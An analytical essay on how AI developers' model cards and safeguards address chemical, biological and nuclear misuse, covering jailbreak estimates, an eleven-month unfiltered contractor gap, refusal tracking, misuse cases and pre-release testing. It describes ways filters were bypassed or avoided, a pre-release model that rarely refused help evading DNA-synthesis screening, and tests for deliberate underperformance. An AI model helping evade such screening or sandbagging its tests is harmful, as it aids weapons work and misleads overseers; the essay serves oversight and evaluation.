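Anthropic's figures suggest that the same filter could stop a project that needs a model's help for months but do little about one that needs it for a day. Before February, Anthropic had predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, someone who needed help throughout a 90-day project could expect to have it on about nine of those days. Someone who needed help on only one day would have about a 96% chance of getting it within a month, if each day's chance were independent. In practice, the days when a jailbreak was available would probably come in clusters,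 which would lower that chance, and Anthropic knew of no such day in the six months or more before its report.

Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. In that case the company would have less confidence in its safeguards, but they would still have some value because the filters are meant to block brief requests too.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the assumption some support, since most novices failed to finish the core tasks even with weeks of access to models. But a newer model might give more useful advice in one answer. In August, Anthropic added that its models' poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unlikely to help much. That does not answer Mowshowitz's point about an attacker with only one problem left, who may need a specific fact rather than strategic advice.

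### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Around August 2025, soon after the leading companies began relying on safeguards, Zach Stein-Perlman examined their claims in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined their filters reasonably well and given decent evidence that they were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI, which makes Grok, claimed its model refused almost all harmful requests, but Stein-Perlman noted that the model did not refuse direct questions about making a known chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow filters that worked well within their scope.

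Stein-Perlman was more critical of the companies' protection against theft. Anthropic's security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle model weights. He said Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, presumably because it could not meet the old version. He argued that a company vulnerable to many of its own staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not specify which attackers it could keep out. He believed Google DeepMind's modest claim about its security but considered that level too low for its models. He found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers very implausible.

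None of the companies seems to have replied to Stein-Perlman directly. Anthropic's August 2026 report partly answers his complaint about openness by stating plainly which attackers the company's security does not cover, but those attackers remain uncovered. He considers misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem compared with stolen weights, partly because attackers can turn to open-weight models and to models with weak safeguards.

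He also wrote that even where a company's safeguards looked adequate, it was unclear whether the company applied them all the time. When he wrote that, Anthropic's filters had a large gap that the company did not yet know about.

### Eleven months without filters

Like other AI companies, Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it finds many of them through outside firms. It introduced its blocking filters for biology in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the human feedback platforms these contractors use. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. The outside firms had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers covered by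 its lower threshold.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of content the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings.

Anthropic's February account of who was exempt from the filters left out the contractors, who outnumbered the non-government users it listed by almost five to one. A footnote in Anthropic's February report says that a period when the filters are down and the model answers harmful questions is worse than one when a universal jailbreak is available. It predicts that such events will be rare, although the contractors' unfiltered access had by then lasted about nine months.

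Anthropic had checks that might have caught such a fault. It regularly reviewed where its models were running, and sent identical test questions to its own service and two cloud platforms to confirm that the filters blocked the same material on each. But these checks could find faults only in places Anthropic had thought to include. In August it admitted that its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

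After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had both beneficial and potentially dangerous uses.

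This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap for sustained work on a weapon. It is less complete than it looks from the numbers, because it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises disguised dangerous material. The check on the safety-testing transcripts was also light. If three of the 378 had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time.

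Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument again assumes that an attacker needs sustained help, but one person could get that help over many short conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each. Most of these were presumably ordinary paid work, so the lack of suspicious content is more reassuring than the shortness of the conversations.

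The company corrects its February rating from "very low" to "low" and says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That admission matters more than the new rating because it affects how far readers can trust every other statement about safeguards. A card describes the safeguards that the developer believes are in place, and even an honest and careful developer can be wrong.

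Better filters don't protect traffic that they aren't applied to. Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and that a company has forgotten to switch it on for 1% of its traffic. Out of 100,000 dangerous requests spread evenly across the traffic, about 1,100 get through, and 1,000 of those come from the unfiltered 1%. If the company makes the filter ten times better, about 1,010 still get through. A bug bounty would measure the improvement in the filter but would not reveal the unfiltered traffic. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone told him they had got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

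A smaller failure on the same platforms supports him. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered only through an outside tip that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. They could use Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights or reached customer data.

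Anthropic says it publishes these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable. If a company's card mentions no such failure, the company may have had none or may not have found one yet.

### Refusals after launch

Outsiders can question a public model repeatedly and count its refusals, though they can't see a fault on a private platform. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that SecureBio built for this purpose. Fifteen PhD-level specialists wrote the test's 542 questions. Of these, 398 concern dangerous topics, and a model should refuse to answer them for the general public. SecureBio thinks that verified researchers should get answers to 149 of these and that nobody should get answers to the rest. A model should answer the other 144 questions, which are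 harmless, although some are borderline.

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused nearly all. Even the strictest open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are freely available. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a filter on the best closed model still blocks access to abilities that open models don't yet have, although if the estimate is right, this protection lasts only a few months for any given ability.

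The same model can also behave differently from one month to the next. SecureBio noticed this while writing up its first results and now repeats the test regularly. The table combines one of SecureBio's early findings with two from its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Period | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About three months in 2026 | Rose from 46% to 74% | Little or no change |
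| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | Steady at about 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, within 97–99% |

Gemini refused many more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones, and Claude became more useful while remaining just as strict. Grok 4.7 answered about 34 more of the 398 dangerous questions than it had a month earlier, an increase too large to put down to chance. SecureBio attributes all three changes mainly to filters around the models, not to the models themselves.

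Neither a card published at launch nor a pre-release test, such as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, can include any of this. Anthropic did say in its November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had been reducing false alarms since Fable 5.1, so someone who wanted to understand the change in Opus 5.5 would have had to read the card for a different model.

BioTIER covers only biology, uses only English and does not test jailbreaks, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that a model could withstand a determined attacker. SecureBio also doesn't yet grade how useful the answers are, and some of Grok's additional answers may have been too vague to help anyone.

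### Five cases from Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people tried to use the company's models for biological research that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. None of them used Fable or Mythos.

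In one case, the filters blocked every request for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found an unauthorised service supplying AI models to dozens of life scientists. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the project's written output.

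Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic says the filters on its stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company describes their help as primarily clerical, but it included ideas for the study and its design. The case suggests that filters can reduce the help an expert gets without blocking it completely.

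In the third case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. A grant application is far from a weapon, but the case gives reason to doubt that useful help always takes weeks, at least for people who already have training and a suitable laboratory.

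The last two cases involved designing toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One of the researchers asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. The filters allowed most of this work by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were professionals studying new compounds.

The cases are weak evidence of how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can describe only what it detected. It also withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but prevents outsiders from checking its interpretation. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent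 biological threat.

None of the five cases involved an untrained individual trying to make a known weapon, the danger that Anthropic's filters mainly address. Perhaps few such people try, or perhaps the filters discourage them early; five selected cases aren't enough to tell which. The cases do show that some trained scientists with institutional support want these models enough to break the rules to get them, which makes the weaker protection against expert users more worrying.

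*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of voluntary consultations with the companies. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't prevent misuse of advanced biology, because they can't reliably detect a user's intent. It wants to offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, with filters on the most dangerous material and enough stored data to detect misuse. This approach makes sense, but it depends heavily on vetting, and Anthropic has published its vetting procedures without their error rates.

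## What do the cards say about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons?

Nearly all the tests, trials and filters described so far concern biology. Developers publish much less about chemical weapons, and almost nothing about nuclear weapons or radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Developers focus on biology because the worst biological attacks would be so severe, but this leaves readers with little information about how much a model could help with the other three kinds of weapon.

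### Biology as an indicator for chemistry

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a single rating for biology and chemistry and based it on biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. OpenAI's safeguards cover both fields, but the three detailed attack scenarios it developed to test them all involve pathogens. To prepare for models at the upper threshold, it held a workshop for 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The specialists it mentions are virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers who combine AI with biology. The GPT-6.2 card follows the same pattern.

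To justify a combined rating, OpenAI needs to show both that a limited testing budget should go to biology and that a model's biology scores predict its ability in chemistry. In the Astra card, it argues only for the first. Severity is a good reason to focus testing on biology, but it doesn't show that biology scores predict ability in chemistry.

The second claim is most plausible for beginners. In either field, a beginner has to follow a written procedure, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. A model that can diagnose a failed biology experiment from a description can probably do something similar for a failed chemical reaction. But the practical problems differ. Living material can die, mutate or become contaminated, while chemical work can injure the person doing it. A chemical weapon also doesn't multiply, so obtaining ingredients and working at scale matter more. OpenAI's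 troubleshooting tests don't measure help with either task.

Brent and McKelvey reason from chemistry to biology, using an extremist's success in making an explosive to question whether practical skill is much of a barrier in biology. If the two fields are too different for OpenAI's inference from biology to chemistry to hold, Brent and McKelvey's inference is doubtful too.

A mistake would matter more at the Critical threshold than at the High one. If OpenAI is wrong to treat Astra as High in chemistry, it restricts some chemistry questions unnecessarily. But OpenAI concluded that Astra is not Critical in the combined category because the model failed four tests about viruses and proteins. Predicting how a small molecule behaves is a different problem. A model better at chemical design than at biological design could fail all four tests and still be dangerous, and OpenAI's safeguards would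 then be too weak.

The newer exploratory tests hardly fill this gap. EUREKA-Bench includes tasks on molecular properties, according to Turner, but it is still a test of computational biology.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that biology is a good indicator of how much a model helps in the other CBRN fields. Biology showed the least uplift of the four, so a developer that had tested only biology would have underestimated the model's help in the other three. But the chemical result fell short of the researchers' standard for material uplift, so the trial doesn't show that the model was dangerous in chemistry.

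### Chemical tests

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the tests that eight developers had disclosed for their leading models. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI had tested Grok 4, on the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, either itself or through outsiders. Meta said it had assessed whether Llama 4 could help attackers plan or carry out attacks with such weapons, but gave no details of its methods. The institute found no mention of chemical or biological testing for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

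Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, for the same reasons as in biology. Google DeepMind also had specialists assess Gemini's answers to open-ended questions, but the institute lists only biological, radiological and nuclear topics for that exercise. OpenAI used the same public question set in the Astra card, but only to test whether the model could underperform on purpose, and it gave no separate chemistry score.

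Anthropic has since run a small uplift trial with chemists for Mythos 5 and consulted three chemistry experts about Mythos 5.1. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again gives a single verdict for chemical and biological weapons. It reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the upper threshold. So any doubts about the chemical evidence for Mythos 5.1 probably apply to Opus 5.5 too.

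Readers can't tell from the names of the safeguards how much chemical material the filters now block. Anthropic says it released Opus 5.5 with "expanded biological safeguards", and in its November announcement of Fable 5.2 it mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Chemistry may still be protected, because the protections introduced with Opus 4 were meant to cover all four CBRN fields. But Anthropic explained in 2025 that it had concentrated first on biological weapons when developing both its tests and its safeguards.

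### How nuclear weapons left the frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had a single category for all CBRN weapons, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reduced the weapons category to biology and chemistry. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of "research categories", which it thinks need more work but which have no thresholds for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The capability section of the Astra card contains no nuclear or radiological test.

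Anthropic later made a similar change. In October 2024, it described planned safeguards against misuse of its models for CBRN weapons, and the threshold it added in March 2025 for help to state programmes also covered all four fields. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it listed four categories of catastrophic risk, and the two about weapons covered only chemical and biological ones. The change notes on its policy page don't explain why the company dropped nuclear and radiological weapons.

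The first Risk Report partly explains why it leaves out nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the report focuses on a small number of especially important catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and other research deal with other concerns. It says it will use separate documents to meet any legal requirements that go beyond the report. The omission therefore shows that Anthropic gave nuclear weapons lower priority, not that it had found its models harmless in this area.

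Google DeepMind still uses one threshold for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, with a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning. The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below both. Because a single verdict covers four very different fields, readers can't tell how much of the evidence was about nuclear weapons.

### Testing secret knowledge

To test a model's knowledge of biology, a company can hire virologists to write difficult questions and agree on the answers. It can't easily do this for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Without access to it, the company's staff may not know which questions matter or whether a model's answer is right. Experts with access can't put the correct answers in a public test. Even a detailed list of the model's mistakes could help an attacker by showing which of the model's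 other claims to trust.

Secrecy limits testing but doesn't prevent it. Google DeepMind had specialists assess Gemini's answers on nuclear topics, and Gupta and colleagues had experts grade nuclear attack plans. Such tests can show whether a model explains public information well or helps with planning. They are less useful for detecting whether it has worked out something secret, which is arguably more worrying as models get better at physics and engineering.

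A company therefore needs a government partner for the most sensitive tests. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile and for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure environment, but Anthropic's account of the partnership doesn't include what they found. The two organisations then built a filter to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

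### What the nuclear filter's accuracy means

The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs, keeping the level of secrecy low enough to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a filter. It then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the filter. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic improved the filter and repeated the process. Artificial prompts let Anthropic test the filter without showing the agency its users' conversations or seeing classified material itself.

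In this test, the filter caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Since all the errors were missed worrying prompts, these figures reveal how many of the prompts were worrying:

share of worrying prompts = (100% − 96.2%) / (100% − 94.8%) ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were worrying and 81 harmless. Zero false alarms among 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is zero. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

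Even a low false-alarm rate matters in real use, where most people who mention nuclear weapons are students, journalists or people following the news. Suppose 100 of 100,000 nuclear conversations are worrying and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch about 95 of the worrying ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. After Anthropic started using the filter, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless.

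The test behind the 94.8% detection rate may also have been easier than real use, because the prompts came from the same list and examples that shaped the filter, and Anthropic adjusted the filter between rounds. Anthropic says its artificial prompts were clearer than actual conversations, and it doesn't describe them as attempts to disguise a request. In a more realistic check, the filter caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

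When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, it was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. The work shows that a company and a government agency can build a safeguard together without sharing all their secrets. It provides no evidence about how much a model could help someone who got past the filter.

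### The argument from scarce material

The usual argument for giving nuclear tests low priority is that the main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the material, which a chatbot can't supply, rather than understanding the physics. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide, and governments guard existing stocks. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic thinks materials may have become less of a barrier.

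As an invented example, suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough material and, if it does, a 10% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the chance of building the weapon to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 50,000, an increase of only 1 in 100,000.

This argument is strong for terrorists and amateurs, as long as the model doesn't also help them get the material. It is weaker for states. If a government already has the material, the same help would raise its chance of success from 10% to 20%, although such a state probably has its own experts and needs less help. A model might also reduce the scarcity itself by helping a state with the industrial work of producing material. Developers would need to test this possibility before ruling it out, and they would probably need a government's help to do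 so.

The argument hardly applies to radiological weapons, because hospitals and industry use radioactive materials that are much easier to find than weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. A better reason to give these weapons low priority is that they would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion or a pandemic. That may be enough to keep them out of a framework about catastrophes. Still, Gupta and colleagues found clear uplift only for radiological weapons, and the Astra card reports no tests for them.

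The scarcity of nuclear material therefore justifies spending less on testing models for nuclear risks than for biological ones, but it doesn't justify skipping the nuclear tests. Specialists still treat the subject as open. More than 100 of them met in California in April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

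### When a card is silent

A model card might not mention nuclear weapons because the developer ran no tests, because a government ran tests and kept the results secret, or because the developer's framework doesn't cover the subject. The omission is evidence of safety only if the developer would have reported a bad result. If the tests were classified, the developer might have to withhold the results whether they were good or bad, so the omission is no reason to be more or less worried.

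When a card doesn't cover chemical risks, the gap is easier to interpret if the developer puts chemical and biological risks in one category. OpenAI has committed to applying its High safeguards to both chemical and biological misuse of Astra, even though it inferred the chemical part of the rating. Nuclear weapons have no rating to trigger such a commitment, and readers have to look outside the card for any safeguards. One such safeguard is Anthropic's filter, which the company was already using when it removed nuclear weapons from the catastrophic risks in its policy.

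Without revealing secrets, developers could state whether a government agency had tested the model, which version it tested and when, and whether the company changed anything as a result. These details would matter most for new models, since the NNSA's first year of testing ended in 2025 and covered systems much weaker than today's. The Astra card doesn't include them, so a reader can conclude only that nuclear ability played no part in the published rating.

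## Can outsiders check what the labs say?

Most of the evidence about what these models can do comes from the companies that sell them. A developer chooses the tests, usually runs them, and decides which scores would be worrying and which details to publish. An outsider who doubts the result can study the published methods, test the model directly, or rely on somebody who has seen the unpublished evidence. Checking claims about weapons is harder than checking claims about most subjects, because some of the details a critic needs would also help an attacker.

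### What a reader needs to know

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in model cards. Its checklist draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A card that meets the standard states which danger each test relates to and what score would rule the ability in or out. It gives the number of questions, an example and the marking method. It identifies the version of the model, the safeguards that were on during the test, and the steps testers took to get the model's best performance. Scores come with margins of error and a human comparison, or a reason for not having one. The card also explains how the results led to the verdict, what would have changed it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

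Small omissions can make a score nearly useless. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers can't tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult planning. The test is also so short that a model scoring 80% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 66% to 94%.

Changing a test's format can completely hide a model's progress. In its card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on its harder standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which would be a difference of about 29 correct answers on the full set of 322 questions.

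STREAM covers how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could describe a useless test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues still think that good reporting would make misleading claims harder to sustain, and they point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also say that several teams often prepare a card under intense time pressure, and that a shared checklist makes them less likely to forget something important.

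### How the 2025 cards scored

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each benchmark separately, because a company might document one test well and another badly. Some criteria don't apply to every test, so the totals differ.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
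| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores to Google DeepMind's results, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of its six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the human scores came from the harder version of the test. Even so, including the human scores would have changed most readers' impression of the model.

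A card combining the best practices from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. None of the three cards included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned its conclusion.

These scores have limitations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the cards before the standard existed, and all three people who scored them had helped to write it. The exercise also left out uplift trials and expert red teaming. Two of the scorers usually assessed each test independently, though, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

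Epoch AI found that benchmarks were the only kind of biological risk evaluation in the model cards it examined whose results a reader could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. For the other kinds, the cards gave too little information to work out what the measured performance meant. Epoch AI calculated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, so the missing information affects the largest share of evaluations at Anthropic and the smallest at Google DeepMind.

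### Better reporting, harder verdicts

OpenAI's reporting has improved since o3. Its card for GPT-6 Astra gives the size, human comparison and pass mark of each lower-threshold test. By publishing the pass marks, OpenAI comes close to saying what results would have changed its verdict. The table of contents of its GPT-6.2 card separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Without that separation, a company with a dozen results could give most weight to whichever ones suited it. The GPT-6.2 card also has a public change log.

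Anthropic has become much more open about its mistakes, and Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose. But its verdicts have become harder to check. In 2025 a reader could compare a model's score with a threshold, whereas for Mythos 5.1 the reader has to trust a few experts' ratings, which are based on conversations that no outsider can repeat.

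So the companies now document their benchmarks better, but benchmarks have less influence on their risk decisions. A version of STREAM for expert reviews would help. Companies could use it to report how they recruited their experts, how much the experts disagreed, and whether the experts saw one another's opinions before rating the model.

### Developers that publish less

Other developers disclose less than the three that Reed and colleagues examined. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Meta gave no methods and DeepSeek reported no tests. Stein-Perlman disputed xAI's claim about refusals.

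Amazon's staff produced some of the most carefully documented evidence in the trial by Gupta and colleagues, but they did not name the model. Customers therefore can't use the result to judge a particular Amazon product, although researchers can learn a lot from the method.

A model can be easy to test even if its developer publishes little about it. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Mistral release the weights of many of their models, so a researcher with enough computing power can download one, remove its refusals and measure what it can do. Nobody can do this with a closed model unless the company grants access. Outsiders may therefore know more about what an undocumented open model can do than about a closed model with a long model card.

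This does not excuse the missing documents, because outside tests of an open model usually come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. The tests also cost money, and testers have to choose among many models. A developer that tests before release can still decide not to publish the weights.

### What developers leave out

Some secrecy is justified. Someone could learn how to make a weapon from a full list of test questions and answers, or use a precise account of a filter's weaknesses to get past it. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable for testing later models.

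Companies also redact for other reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a shortened version of an internal document, and its introduction lists three kinds of material in the longer version: company secrets, information that could help attackers, and analyses that staff were still refining. Only the second concerns public safety. The others may also be good reasons to redact, but readers can't tell which reason applies to a given passage. A company could also redact a passage to hide a weak argument or an embarrassing result.

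McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave the sensitive details out of their cards, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when they marked the cards. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they don't have to rely only on the company's own account.

SecureBio has stricter rules for the reports it writes about other companies' models. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to conceal how a model performed. SecureBio also states whether the missing material significantly affects its conclusions. Developers could easily do the same for their own redactions, so that readers would know how much a gap matters without learning what was removed.

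### SecureBio's tests of the Astra models

OpenAI has let SecureBio test several models before release. SecureBio received three versions of GPT-6.2 Astra: one with its normal safeguards, one with the biology filters off, and one with neither filters nor refusal training. SecureBio could compare them to measure the model's capabilities separately from its refusals.

Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The model refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test of this, whereas GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, had refused every request even with the filters off. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That is less dangerous than full cooperation, but SecureBio warned that a person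 could apply the same help to something harmful.

With all safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8% under the same conditions, so the new model had not become better at the task. OpenAI had weakened the refusals between the two models, and either had not noticed or had not fixed the problem before SecureBio found it.

Every version with normal safeguards refused the whole test, because the filters blocked it. The failure still mattered, since filters can fail and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. As an invented example, suppose that a filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and that a model refuses 99% of those that get through. Of 10,000 dangerous requests, one would get an answer. If the model refused only 2.1% of them, about 98 would. (The example assumes that a request which fools the filter is no more likely than others to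 fool the model, which is probably too optimistic.)

OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the public release, and with the filters off it refused every request in the test. The chance to fix problems before release is the main advantage of testing early. It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond this test, because a developer that learns where its model failed may fix only that weakness and not similar ones. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks secret, withholding answers and forbidding companies to train on its material, but a perfect score on the test that revealed a problem is still weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test.

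SecureBio also had GPT-6.2 Astra rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers describing them. Without safeguards, the model reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task, so some of its copies were better than the originals. On written tests, it did slightly better than earlier models on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

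SecureBio has also published less flattering conclusions. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. SecureBio's biologists judged that a version without safeguards gave experts meaningful help on work with both beneficial and harmful uses, although it still needed a human's judgement. After the limited release, SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk questions, compared with over 90% for the best models.

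### Reviewers who see the unpublished evidence

A reviewer needs a company's records to check whether it interpreted its own trials fairly and described its safeguards correctly, because testing the model can't show either.

The best example so far of an outside check concerns AI automating research, not weapons. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report with access to unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown it. A survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

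Someone reading only Anthropic's summary could hardly have noticed the miscounted answer. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company initially got wrong.

SecureBio has described a similar arrangement for weapons in its review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The outside assessor would see all the unpublished data behind a verdict, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own view of the risk. This would suit the current evidence well, because the assessor could read what the experts wrote and judge whether the company summarized it fairly.

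Anthropic does not yet do this for every major release. It gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. The omission is hard to justify because Anthropic was less sure of its verdict on those abilities than of its earlier verdicts.

The August Risk Report had no commissioned outside review either. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand one but had not done so. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had proposed that governments require frontier developers to use external evaluators. Anthropic could have followed its own proposal in the meantime, though a company may reasonably want a rule that also binds its competitors.

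Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos 5, a Claude model, to review the section on misalignment, and gave it access to internal documents, code and staff messages. Anthropic wanted to know whether the section misrepresented anything, left anything out or redacted too much. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful. It also disclosed that the reviewer was a Claude model assessing Anthropic's view of Claude models.

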